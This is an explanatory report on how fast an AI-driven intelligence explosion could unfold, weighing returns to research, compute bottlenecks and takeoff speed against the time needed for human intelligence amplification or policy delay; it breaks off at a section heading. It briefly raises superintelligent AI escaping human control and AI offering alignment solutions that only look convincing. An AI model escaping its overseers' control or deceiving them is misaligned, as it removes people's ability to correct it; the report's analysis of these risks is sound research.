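# How fast an intelligence explosion could be, and whether it leaves time for human enhancement or slower AI progress

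## What is an intelligence explosion, and why would its speed matter for biology?

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research, so that years of advances happen in months or less. The British statistician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s, and for decades it got more attention on internet forums and in popular books than in universities. But in September 2026, a group including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments to prepare for one. Their paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), describes the evidence as preliminary but the possibility as serious.

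The feared end point is superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some people who think nobody yet knows how to make it safe want humanity to be better prepared before it arrives. They have proposed raising human intelligence by biological means so that more capable people work on the problem, slowing or halting AI development, and using AI too limited to be dangerous to speed up the biology. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, combines these ideas. It proposes shutting down frontier AI development, working on enhancing humans, and perhaps letting AI built for biotechnology help.

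Each of these plans takes years. Children with altered genomes have to grow up, governments have to negotiate an agreement and check that others keep it, and laboratory experiments can't finish until cells grow. The time available depends on how soon AI reaches certain levels of capability and how quickly it advances beyond them.

### Good's argument

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, first pictured the process as a series of steps. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he supposed that engineers would begin with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, one at the level of the baby Newton. They would then educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask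 it to design a larger and far more economical one. After that he expected "explosive" progress in science, far faster than any before. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

The better-known version came three years later. Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often leave out that condition when they quote Good, but flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reproduces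 the full paragraph. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early. People who now want to delay it accept his account of how machines would improve themselves but disagree that they should be built soon.

In the argument for an intelligence explosion, AI systems do AI research that produces better AI systems. Those systems then do more and better research, and the cycle repeats.

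The strength of the feedback loop depends on the automation of AI research, which is the share of the work of building AI that AI systems do themselves. Full automation means they can do all of it. Until then, people still do part of the work, and better AI speeds up only the rest. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's figures, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

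Better computer chips have long run better tools for designing chips, so this kind of feedback is not new. But people did most of the designing, and their numbers grew slowly, whereas AI systems can be copied. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI today, and automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the same paper.

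Good's reasoning does not include a timescale. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out the argument as premises that there will be AI of human level, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, and that superintelligence will follow soon after that. He takes "soon after" to mean "within decades", remarks that "within years" would not be unreasonable, and notes that some people would say days for the last step. The argument works equally well with any of these timescales, but a plan to raise a generation of more capable children depends on which one is right.

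Chalmers also qualifies each premise with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, and his examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A treaty against building superintelligence would count as active prevention, so Good's argument doesn't rule out a policy delay. In this report, a policy delay means extra years before superintelligence that people gain by deliberately slowing or halting AI development.

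### Software and hardware

AI research can improve both compute and software. Compute is the hardware and processing that developers use to train AI, run it and carry out experiments. Chan and colleagues use "software" broadly to include algorithms, code, training data and the way research is organised.

The important difference is how long an improvement takes to feed back into research. If an AI system finds a training method that yields a better model from the same chips, its developer can put the new model to work on research almost as soon as it exists, in data centres that are already running. If the system designs a better chip, someone has to manufacture it, often after building or refitting a factory, and then install it in a data centre that needs land and electricity. Chan and colleagues estimate that this typically takes years.

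The fastest scenarios involve a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms, data and training methods drive progress without any growth in computing hardware. A hardware-driven explosion is also possible, but it has to wait for construction crews, at least until robots can do that work.

An older argument shows how much the wait matters. Chalmers calls it the "speed explosion" and traces it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, with a short version by Yudkowsky in 1996. Assume that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once the designers are themselves AIs running on the newest computers, they get through two years of work in one calendar year after the first doubling, in six months after the second, and in three months after the third. The total time is

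2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and within those four years the number of doublings is infinite. As Chalmers says, physics forbids that ending. There is a more ordinary problem as well. The sum assumes that everything involved in making a faster computer shrinks in step with the designers' thinking time. Thinking does shrink. Pouring concrete and etching silicon don't, or not by themselves, and if each round includes even one year of construction then ten rounds take more than ten years.

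Software can be improved without manufacturing anything, but its progress still has limits. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and researchers need compute to test their ideas. Good's argument isn't enough to determine whether the software loop would speed up or fizzle out under those conditions, because that depends on growth rates.

### Human intelligence amplification

Human intelligence amplification is any method of making people substantially more intelligent. Candidates include germline methods, which select or edit the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm so that the effect appears in the child, and attempts to improve adult brains with gene editing, implants or transplanted tissue. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, tsvibt, the pen name of the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, sets the goal of creating many people who are seven standard deviations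 (SD) above the mean. One SD is 15 IQ points, so this would mean an IQ of 205 if the scale went that far. He puts the natural frequency at one person in a trillion, so a world of eight billion should contain nobody at that level.

Good had already connected this project with AI in 1962. He wrote that if machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, the main hope for explosive progress would lie with "specially bred men and women", who might then find a way to raise the ceiling. Today's advocates mostly want such people to make AI safe or find a way to do without it instead.

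Their case starts from the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. If Anyone Builds It treats the problem as solvable in principle but beyond present researchers, who cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks convincing. Yudkowsky and Soares object to handing the problem to AI, because an AI able to solve it would be intelligent enough to be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. More intelligent humans, by contrast, would start with ordinary human motives. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might also learn to notice when they are fooling themselves, which matters a great deal if humanity cannot recover from its first serious mistake with superintelligence.

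tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, adds a motive from economics. People say they want advanced AI for cures, inventions and cheap goods, and a society with millions of geniuses producing those things would have less reason to gamble. He also states the main objection to his own programme: some of the new geniuses would go to work on building the dangerous AI, and so bring it closer.

Either way, the plan needs a lot of time, as its supporters admit. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the enhanced researchers "a significant number of years or decades" to work on alignment, and says they could not win a six-year race against the AI industry. *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, a 2026 defence of germline methods, concedes that these methods are almost useless if artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes within 15 years. AGI usually means AI that matches humans in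 all areas, though writers use the term loosely. The FAQ uses it to mean a strong version that could improve itself and take over the world soon after its creation.

The same dispute appears in the comments on tsvibt's *Overview*. He lists "the baby has to grow up" as a drawback of germline engineering, but adds that there is probably time. A commenter who had spent several years researching human enhancement before moving to AI alignment replied that there is nowhere near enough time for even one generation. The commenter agreed that germline engineering could do a lot given enough generations, so their disagreement was about AI.

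### Timeline and takeoff speed

The speed of AI progress can refer to either timelines or takeoff speed. A timeline is the number of years until AI reaches a stated level, such as full automation of AI research. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI moves from one level to a much higher one, for example from full automation of AI research to superintelligence. Someone can expect the first level in three years and the second a decade after that, or expect little progress for a generation and then both levels within a few months.

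To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose full automation of AI research arrives in either 5 or 25 years, and the takeoff from there to superintelligence lasts either six months or ten years.

| | Fast takeoff (6 months) | Slow takeoff (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| **Soon (5 years)** | Superintelligence in 5½ years | Superintelligence in 15 years, the last 10 of them alongside AI that can do all AI research |
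| **Late (25 years)** | Superintelligence in 25½ years, with very little time between the first alarm and the end | Superintelligence in 35 years, the last 10 of them alongside AI that can do all AI research |

An intelligence explosion that is soon and fast leaves time for almost no biological work, while one that is late and slow leaves time for a good deal. The other two cases are harder to rank. If the explosion is late and fast, a child born two years from now would be 23 when it began, old enough to have started work on the problem. But biologists would have had only weaker AI to help them for nearly all of that time, and governments might have seen little to alarm them until the final months. If the explosion is early and slow, the same child would be 13 when superintelligence arrived. But biologists would have had ten years with AI systems good enough to replace AI researchers, and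 governments would have had those ten years to watch the acceleration and react. The late, fast case is therefore better for plans that depend on children growing up, and the early, slow case is better for plans that depend on using AI or on politicians responding to something they can see.

The length of a takeoff also depends on how one defines its end. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Chalmers defines it as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, so the same course of events gives a longer takeoff on his definition. Definitions of the start vary too. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, from Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two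 often mean a mild version, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer than it is.

Cotra's remedy is to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who improve batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the classic fast view, a software explosion produces vastly superhuman AI within months. Physical technology hardly changes in the meantime, and then centuries' worth of progress arrives in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI still improves AI at an accelerating rate, but the loop has to include the physical automation of chip-making and everything else AI depends on, so the change takes years and people outside the AI companies can see it coming. She suspects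 that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all. Her fast and slow views correspond closely to the software and hardware routes, and only the slow one would give biologists much new equipment before superintelligence arrived.

Timelines and takeoff speed may be related, but people disagree about whether short timelines make a slow takeoff more or less likely. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that many at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest of the four combinations. This was partly because an early arrival would leave less "compute overhang", meaning hardware already in place that better software could suddenly exploit. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* grants that long timelines with an equally slow takeoff would be safer still, because they allow more time beforehand. The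 case for arriving early therefore depends entirely on the claim that it makes a slow takeoff more likely. Cotra expects the opposite, that a slower takeoff probably goes with a longer wait for the first milestone. Both could be partly right. Having less spare hardware when software improves could slow takeoff, while difficulty in speeding up AI research would plausibly slow progress both before and after full automation.

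## When would AI improving AI speed itself up?

If AI systems did all the research on AI software, each improvement would let the same chips do more research. But the next improvement would take more work, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first. Progress would speed up if the amount of research the chips could do grew faster than the work needed for each improvement, and slow down otherwise.

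Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows this with a toy example in which every AI researcher writes one paper a month. At first the hardware can run only one researcher. After two months it has written two papers, which make the software twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling in efficiency takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so progress keeps slowing down.

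Now suppose each doubling takes only half again as much work as the one before, so the work rises from two papers to three and then to four and a half. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and if the pattern continued without limit, infinitely many would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice the work of the one before.

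### The growth equation

The general version of this argument comes from economics, where Charles Jones introduced a similar model in 1995 to explain economic growth. Let A be software efficiency, measured so that doubling A doubles the research a given set of chips can do. If AI does all the research and nobody adds chips, research effort is proportional to A.

Let S be the total research effort to date, human and machine. The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times A doubles for each doubling of S. In other words, A is proportional to S^r, and in percentage terms A grows r times as fast as S. Since S grows by whatever effort the AI systems are making now,

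growth rate of A = r × (current effort ÷ S).

Current effort is proportional to A, and S is proportional to A^(1/r), which is just the definition of r turned round. Dividing one by the other gives

growth rate of A ∝ A ÷ A^(1/r) = A^x, where x = 1 − 1/r.

If r is above 1, x is positive and the growth rate rises as the software improves, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, x is zero. The supply of research and the difficulty of progress grow at the same rate, so efficiency doubles at regular intervals. If r is below 1, x is negative and each doubling takes longer than the last. The software still improves without end in this model, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

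An r of exactly 1 seems an unlikely coincidence. But Eth and Davidson point out that people might keep progress near that threshold by restricting AI research when it seems too fast and relaxing the rules when it seems too slow. Governments did something similar with COVID infections.

### From r to years

Suppose that A is tripling every year when AI takes over all the research. This is close to the historical pace, since training efficiency for language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, according to the research group Epoch AI. Tripling every year is a continuous growth rate of 1.1 a year, because e^1.1 is about 3.

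Call the growth rate g. Since A grows at rate g, and g varies as A^x, g itself grows at the rate x × g. Solving that equation gives

g = 1.1 ÷ (1 − 1.1 x t),

where t is the time in years. Progress is ten times as fast as at the start once the part in brackets has shrunk to 0.1, so the time this takes is

t = 0.9 ÷ (1.1 x).

| r | x | Each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster | Gain in efficiency by then |
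|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 35% longer | Never | |
| 1.0 | 0 | The same | Never | |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 11% shorter | 4.9 years | 1,000,000-fold |
| 1.9 | 0.47 | 28% shorter | 1.7 years | About 130-fold |

At r = 1.2, people might not notice much acceleration for a long time. After two years, progress is less than 60% faster than at the start, and after four years it is still less than four times as fast. The rest of the tenfold speed-up comes in the last eleven months.

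The last column of the table matters because r can't stay above 1 forever. There is a limit to how much even the best software can get out of a fixed set of chips, and r has to fall as software approaches it. Eth and Davidson think the limit is far away. By their estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while growing up and learning, whereas developers were already using nearly 10^26 to train the largest AI systems in early 2025. A hundredfold gain would therefore only make training as efficient as human learning. The r = 1.9 case needs roughly that much room for improvement, and the r = 1.2 case needs a further ten-thousandfold gain. This further gain may be possible, since nothing makes the brain an upper limit, but the comparison with the brain gives no reason to expect it.

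At r = 0.7, the growth rate halves in a little over two years. After ten years, software efficiency that used to triple annually would be growing by 21% a year. It would be about 58 times its starting level, compared with 59,000 times if it had kept tripling.

All these times depend on the starting pace as much as on r. The example assumes that replacing thousands of human researchers with many more AI ones makes no immediate difference to the pace. Eth and Davidson expect a large jump, and illustrate it with a first doubling that takes one month. From that start, a further tenfold speed-up takes about eight months at r = 1.2 and a little over three months at r = 1.9. Even at r = 0.7, where progress eventually fizzles, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year, and the pace would take nearly two years to slow back to a tripling per year. So for a plan that needs decades, an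 r below 1 is reassuring only if that first burst stops short of superintelligence.

### Why another calculation gives 18 months

Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster than it is today within about 1.5 years of full automation. They use an r of 1.39, the average of past estimates from three areas of AI research. With that r, the example above would reach a tenfold speed-up after 2.9 years. Most of the difference between the two times comes from two assumptions.

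The result depends partly on the starting pace. Chan and colleagues use more recent figures, in which software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months, a more than sixfold increase per year. Changing only the starting pace shortens the time from 2.9 years to 1.7.

The other concerns the effect of adding researchers. Their equation is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises and E is current research effort. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. With E proportional to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), and r equals λ ÷ β. The equation in the worked example is the special case where λ is 1. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so their exponent is 0.39, whereas the same r with λ = 1 would give 0.28. Each doubling takes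 about 76% as long as the last, and nine doublings, which are enough for slightly more than a tenfold speed-up, take 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 0.5, with the same r and starting pace, the tenfold speed-up would take 3.5 years. In this model, r determines whether progress accelerates, while how soon it does so depends on r, λ and the starting pace together.

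### Estimating r from the past

AI has never done all of AI research, so every estimate of r comes from a period when people did it. The reasoning is that r should be the same whoever does the work. If software and cumulative research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the first growth rate divided by the second.

Eth and Davidson make a crude estimate of r using algorithms of every kind. A survey by Sherry and Thompson found that the typical algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient each year. Over several decades, the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4, though Eth and Davidson put little trust in it.

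They give more weight to Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, where the compute needed to train a model to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting researchers who had published on both computer vision and deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. The median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Similar work gave 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Most of these have little to do with the software in current AI systems, and the reinforcement learning figure measures savings in data instead of compute.

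Eth and Davidson then adjust these estimates of r upwards. The estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools for the model. These improvements could perhaps double r, and new capabilities could plausibly double it again. Their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. The case for an r much above 2 depends heavily on these adjustments, which are rough judgements of things nobody has measured well.

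Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made new estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers in each field that also dealt with deep learning. The central estimates fall between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models, but the uncertainty is large. Chan and colleagues list the 90% intervals as 0.73 to 2.09 for vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, so only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

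Paper counts are a poor guide to research inside companies, so Ho and Whitfill also tried figures from OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Staff numbers grew at a continuous rate of 0.85 a year and spending on compute at 1.3. They gave compute about two thirds of the weight, in line with its estimated share of research spending, and so estimated that research inputs grew at about 1.15 a year. Language models' training efficiency grew at 1.1. The ratio of efficiency growth to input growth is therefore about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1 above which AI progress would speed itself up.

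With both methods, it is hard to decide whose work to count. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, relies on residual connections, a technique inspired largely by work on computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out that work, and OpenAI's staff numbers leave out everything the company learned from universities. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than research at companies. If so, including it would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r. Their measure of output is also weak, because they had only an average rate of software progress and had to assume it was constant, although reasoning models may have sped it up.

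The larger problem is that past progress may be a poor guide to future progress. Chan and colleagues observe that software and compute grew together throughout the period, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers. The transformer, for instance, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. If so, r would be lower once compute stops growing. Ho and Whitfill calculate that a simple correction for fixed compute would divide their estimates of r by three and put all of them below 1. On the other hand, these estimates may understate how much smarter AI would add to research, because one genius may be worth more than any number of mediocre researchers.

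The number of AI researchers that a data centre can run depends on how much compute a finished model uses, but the published estimates that Chan and colleagues rely on are about the compute needed for training. The two have fallen at similar rates in some cases, but nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar too.

Chan and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, though they admit the data are limited. That seems fair as a claim about diminishing returns alone. The paper counts mostly imply an r above 1, but the OpenAI figures don't, and none of the evidence comes from a period of fixed compute. Ho and Whitfill think more statistics of this kind would add little and would prefer experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software.

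Since r has to fall eventually, Eth and Davidson argue that it is more likely to be above 1 if full automation comes soon, while many improvements remain to be found. If they are right, a short timeline makes a fast takeoff more likely, the opposite of what Altman hoped for in 2023.

### What shape would the curve have?

For any r above 1, the growth equation predicts infinite efficiency on a particular date. In the worked example, efficiency becomes infinite after 5.5 years at r = 1.2 and after 1.9 years at r = 1.9. People who use such models don't expect this to happen, but think the curve could fit well for a while. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) examines which features of the model produce the infinity and finds that fast acceleration doesn't require one.

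Part of the answer is the assumption that growth follows a power of A. Suppose instead that A rises at a speed proportional to A × log A, which could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of researchers rose. The growth rate would keep increasing forever, and A would eventually exceed any ordinary exponential but stay finite at every date. Only a narrow range of equations behaves like this, and Ord would treat it as little more than a curiosity but for a second point.

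The equation also treats feedback as continuous, whereas real AI development happens in rounds. A developer has to finish building a system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If it never drops below some positive minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so A can't become infinite by then.

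Improvement can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shrink fast enough for their total length to be finite. Solomonoff's "speed explosion" does this because each round takes half as long as the last. If the rounds instead lasted 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length would grow without limit and improvement would never reach infinity. The size of the gain in each round matters much less, because even a small fixed gain is enough if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.

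Ord doubts that generation times can approach zero. Designing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and designing a better main training run takes months. An AI system might rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but that alone would soon stop yielding much. Ord therefore finds it plausible that progress would start out exponential, at the speed of human researchers, then accelerate as AI takes over and the generations get shorter. Once they can't get any shorter, progress would become exponential again at a much higher speed, and finally level off as the software approaches its limits.

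On this view, the growth equation could correctly describe the acceleration but wrongly predict how far it goes. Ord doesn't find that comforting, because even a limited acceleration could be drastic. If automation made everything happen ten times faster and then sped up no further, each year would bring a decade of progress, and a child born at the start would live through 180 years of progress before turning 18.

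Ord's analysis also limits what we can learn from an estimate of r. Whether growth ends in a singularity depends on the whole curve, including its future, so measuring r above 1 over a few years is only modest evidence that it will. Near the border between speeding up and fizzling out, tiny differences have large consequences, and the available measurements are rough. He suggests that AI companies report their generation times, which would at least show how much shorter the rounds are getting.

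The choice of measure can also mislead. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes a widely used measure called the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when an AI system has a 50% chance of completing it. A system that never failed at METR's kind of task would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be worse than people at learning new things or having original ideas.

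### Does AI need to get smarter or cheaper?

The standard model describes AI with a single number, so it implies that enough copies of a mediocre AI researcher can always match a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

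Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks that complement one another, so too little work on one holds back the rest. AI can do some of the tasks, and people do the others. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

A lasting acceleration requires AI to improve in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improved, AI would finish its own tasks faster, but the tasks left to people would still limit progress. If only capability improved, the same total amount of AI labour would have to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of improvement has its own version of r. For efficiency, each doubling of research to date must more than double the supply of AI labour. For capability, each doubling must more than double the research that would be possible if AI labour were unlimited and human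 tasks were the only limit.

Tadepalli similarly divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by growth of 0.86 in the research staff of leading companies. The result is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to compute. If research hours are spread across tasks of different lengths as they are in METR's test tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. This puts the capability returns at 3.45, well above 1, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

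That 60% depends on only 15 tasks, the ones in METR's data that took people more than four hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks that took more than one hour gives about 30%, which would cut the capability returns to roughly 1.4. Ord also worries that the time horizon may be a poor measure of general ability. Even so, efficiency looks like the tighter constraint. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the plausible ranges, and efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of them.

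Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together.

The 0.92 figure for efficiency growth combines four estimates. Three lie between 0.92 and 1.17 and are based on the prices of running open models and the compute needed to train language and image models. The fourth, 0.09, comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations and found that most of the gains since 2012 depended on the scale of training. Tadepalli gives this estimate a sixth of the total weight. If it were correct, the efficiency returns would be about 0.1 and the loop could not sustain itself. The estimate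 is probably too low for very large systems, since they can benefit from innovations that only work at scale. Still, whether the loop appears able to sustain itself depends heavily on how much past progress is credited to better ideas rather than to bigger computers.

Returns are so close to 1 that, at the central estimate, lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion in this model. Tadepalli therefore suggests that governments wanting to slow AI could focus on efficiency. A regulator would struggle to apply this idea, however, because the uncertainty is many times larger than 6%.

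The model could underestimate the acceleration for two reasons. It assumes people always keep some share of the tasks, so it doesn't describe what happens after full automation. It also treats an AI system with better judgement than any human about which research to pursue as only a more efficient worker on that one task, although other forecasters expect such judgement to drive much of the acceleration. But the model could also overestimate the acceleration, because it includes the compute needed to run AI researchers but not the compute needed for their experiments.

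## What could slow or stop the acceleration?

### Compute for experiments

An AI company uses its chips both to run AI researchers and to test their ideas. In a software intelligence explosion, AI labour could grow a thousandfold or more while the number of chips stays the same. If every promising idea still needs a large experiment, most of the new researchers will be waiting for chips to run theirs.

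Economists would ask whether research labour and compute are substitutes or complements. A delivery company with ten vans gains nothing from a thousandth driver, so vans and drivers are complements. Gas and electric heating are substitutes, because a house with plenty of one can do without the other. Research labour could substitute for compute if extra researchers chose their experiments so well that they needed far fewer. But they might instead run out of things they can learn just by thinking, and then they would need more compute to make progress.

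A standard formula covers both possibilities:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and Y is the pace of software progress, all set to 1 today. Compute and labour are substitutes if ρ is above 0 and complements if it is below. If ρ = −1, the formula becomes 2 ÷ (1/K + 1/L). With compute unchanged, ten times the labour then gives a pace of about 1.8, and unlimited labour gives only 2. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution instead, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). The dividing line is then σ = 1.

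The table gives the pace of progress, compared with today's, when labour grows and compute doesn't.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling |

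If compute and research labor are complements (ρ below 0), the pace of progress is limited, and it can't stay at that limit for long. Once extra researchers stop adding anything, research effort is effectively constant, so progress keeps slowing as ideas get harder to find. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that, with complements, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. If they did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

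At exactly ρ = 0 there is no ceiling, but progress accelerates only if r (the returns to research effort) times labour's weight in the formula is above 1. If labour and compute have equal weights, r has to be above 2. If compute has two thirds of the weight, r has to be above 3. The second case is equivalent to dividing r by three, the correction that put all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1.

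### What AI companies' spending suggests

Most estimates of ρ come from manufacturing, so Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it for AI research. They collected 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with estimates of headcount, wages, the price of compute and the amount used for research. Over that period, compute became far cheaper relative to staff. A company that can replace people with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the ratio.

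In the baseline version, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is 2.58, so the two are strong substitutes. Each 1% fall in the relative price of compute was associated with about 2.6% more compute per employee.

Whitfill and Wu's other version counts experiments instead of raw compute, because a realistic test of a new idea may have to grow as the largest models grow. It divides each company's research compute by the compute in its main training runs to estimate how many near-frontier experiments the company can run. Training runs grew so quickly that these experiments became more expensive relative to staff even as compute got cheaper, yet companies kept paying for them. This version estimates σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers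 add nothing without extra experiments.

The two estimates still contradict each other under most changes to the data. Using only data from DeepMind, which has the best wage records, gives estimates of 2.30 and −0.01. A different way of calculating compute prices lowers the baseline estimate to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes. Even then, with equal weights, the ceiling would be about 300 times today's pace.

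An important part of the data is weak. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio that the news site The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The baseline also has a problem, because if raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs should have made no difference, but it reversed the answer. The study is therefore better evidence that the choice of measure matters than for either value of σ.

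### Which experiments does research need?

If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many tests on models of a given ability and twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs in the formula then double, so research effort doubles whatever ρ is, and the outcome again depends on whether r is above 1. But if only near-frontier experiments count, better software doesn't let a company run more of them, because it raises the effective compute of the company's research and its main training runs equally.

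Davidson thinks experiments that use less compute will mostly be enough. He replies to the compute objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. He points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips over the past ten years. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run must therefore have fallen, but algorithmic progress didn't slow down.

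Davidson also objects to borrowing ρ from manufacturing. One estimate for American factories puts σ at about 0.7, which implies that even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress at most sixfold. Davidson thinks any limit below tenfold is implausible, because such researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failing ones early. The factory estimates also come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude, and they measure the effect of adding workers rather than of making them smarter. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company whose researchers were all as good as its best would progress six times as fast as one whose researchers were all average.

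Economists also tend to find higher values of ρ over longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around the inputs they have plenty of. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise in days or weeks.

His own guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that compute wouldn't hold back an explosion until its later stages. The table supports this for the first tenfold increase in labour, where the value of ρ makes little difference across the whole range. But after a thousandfold increase, progress is already three times slower at −0.2 than at 0.

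### Ideas that pay off only in large models

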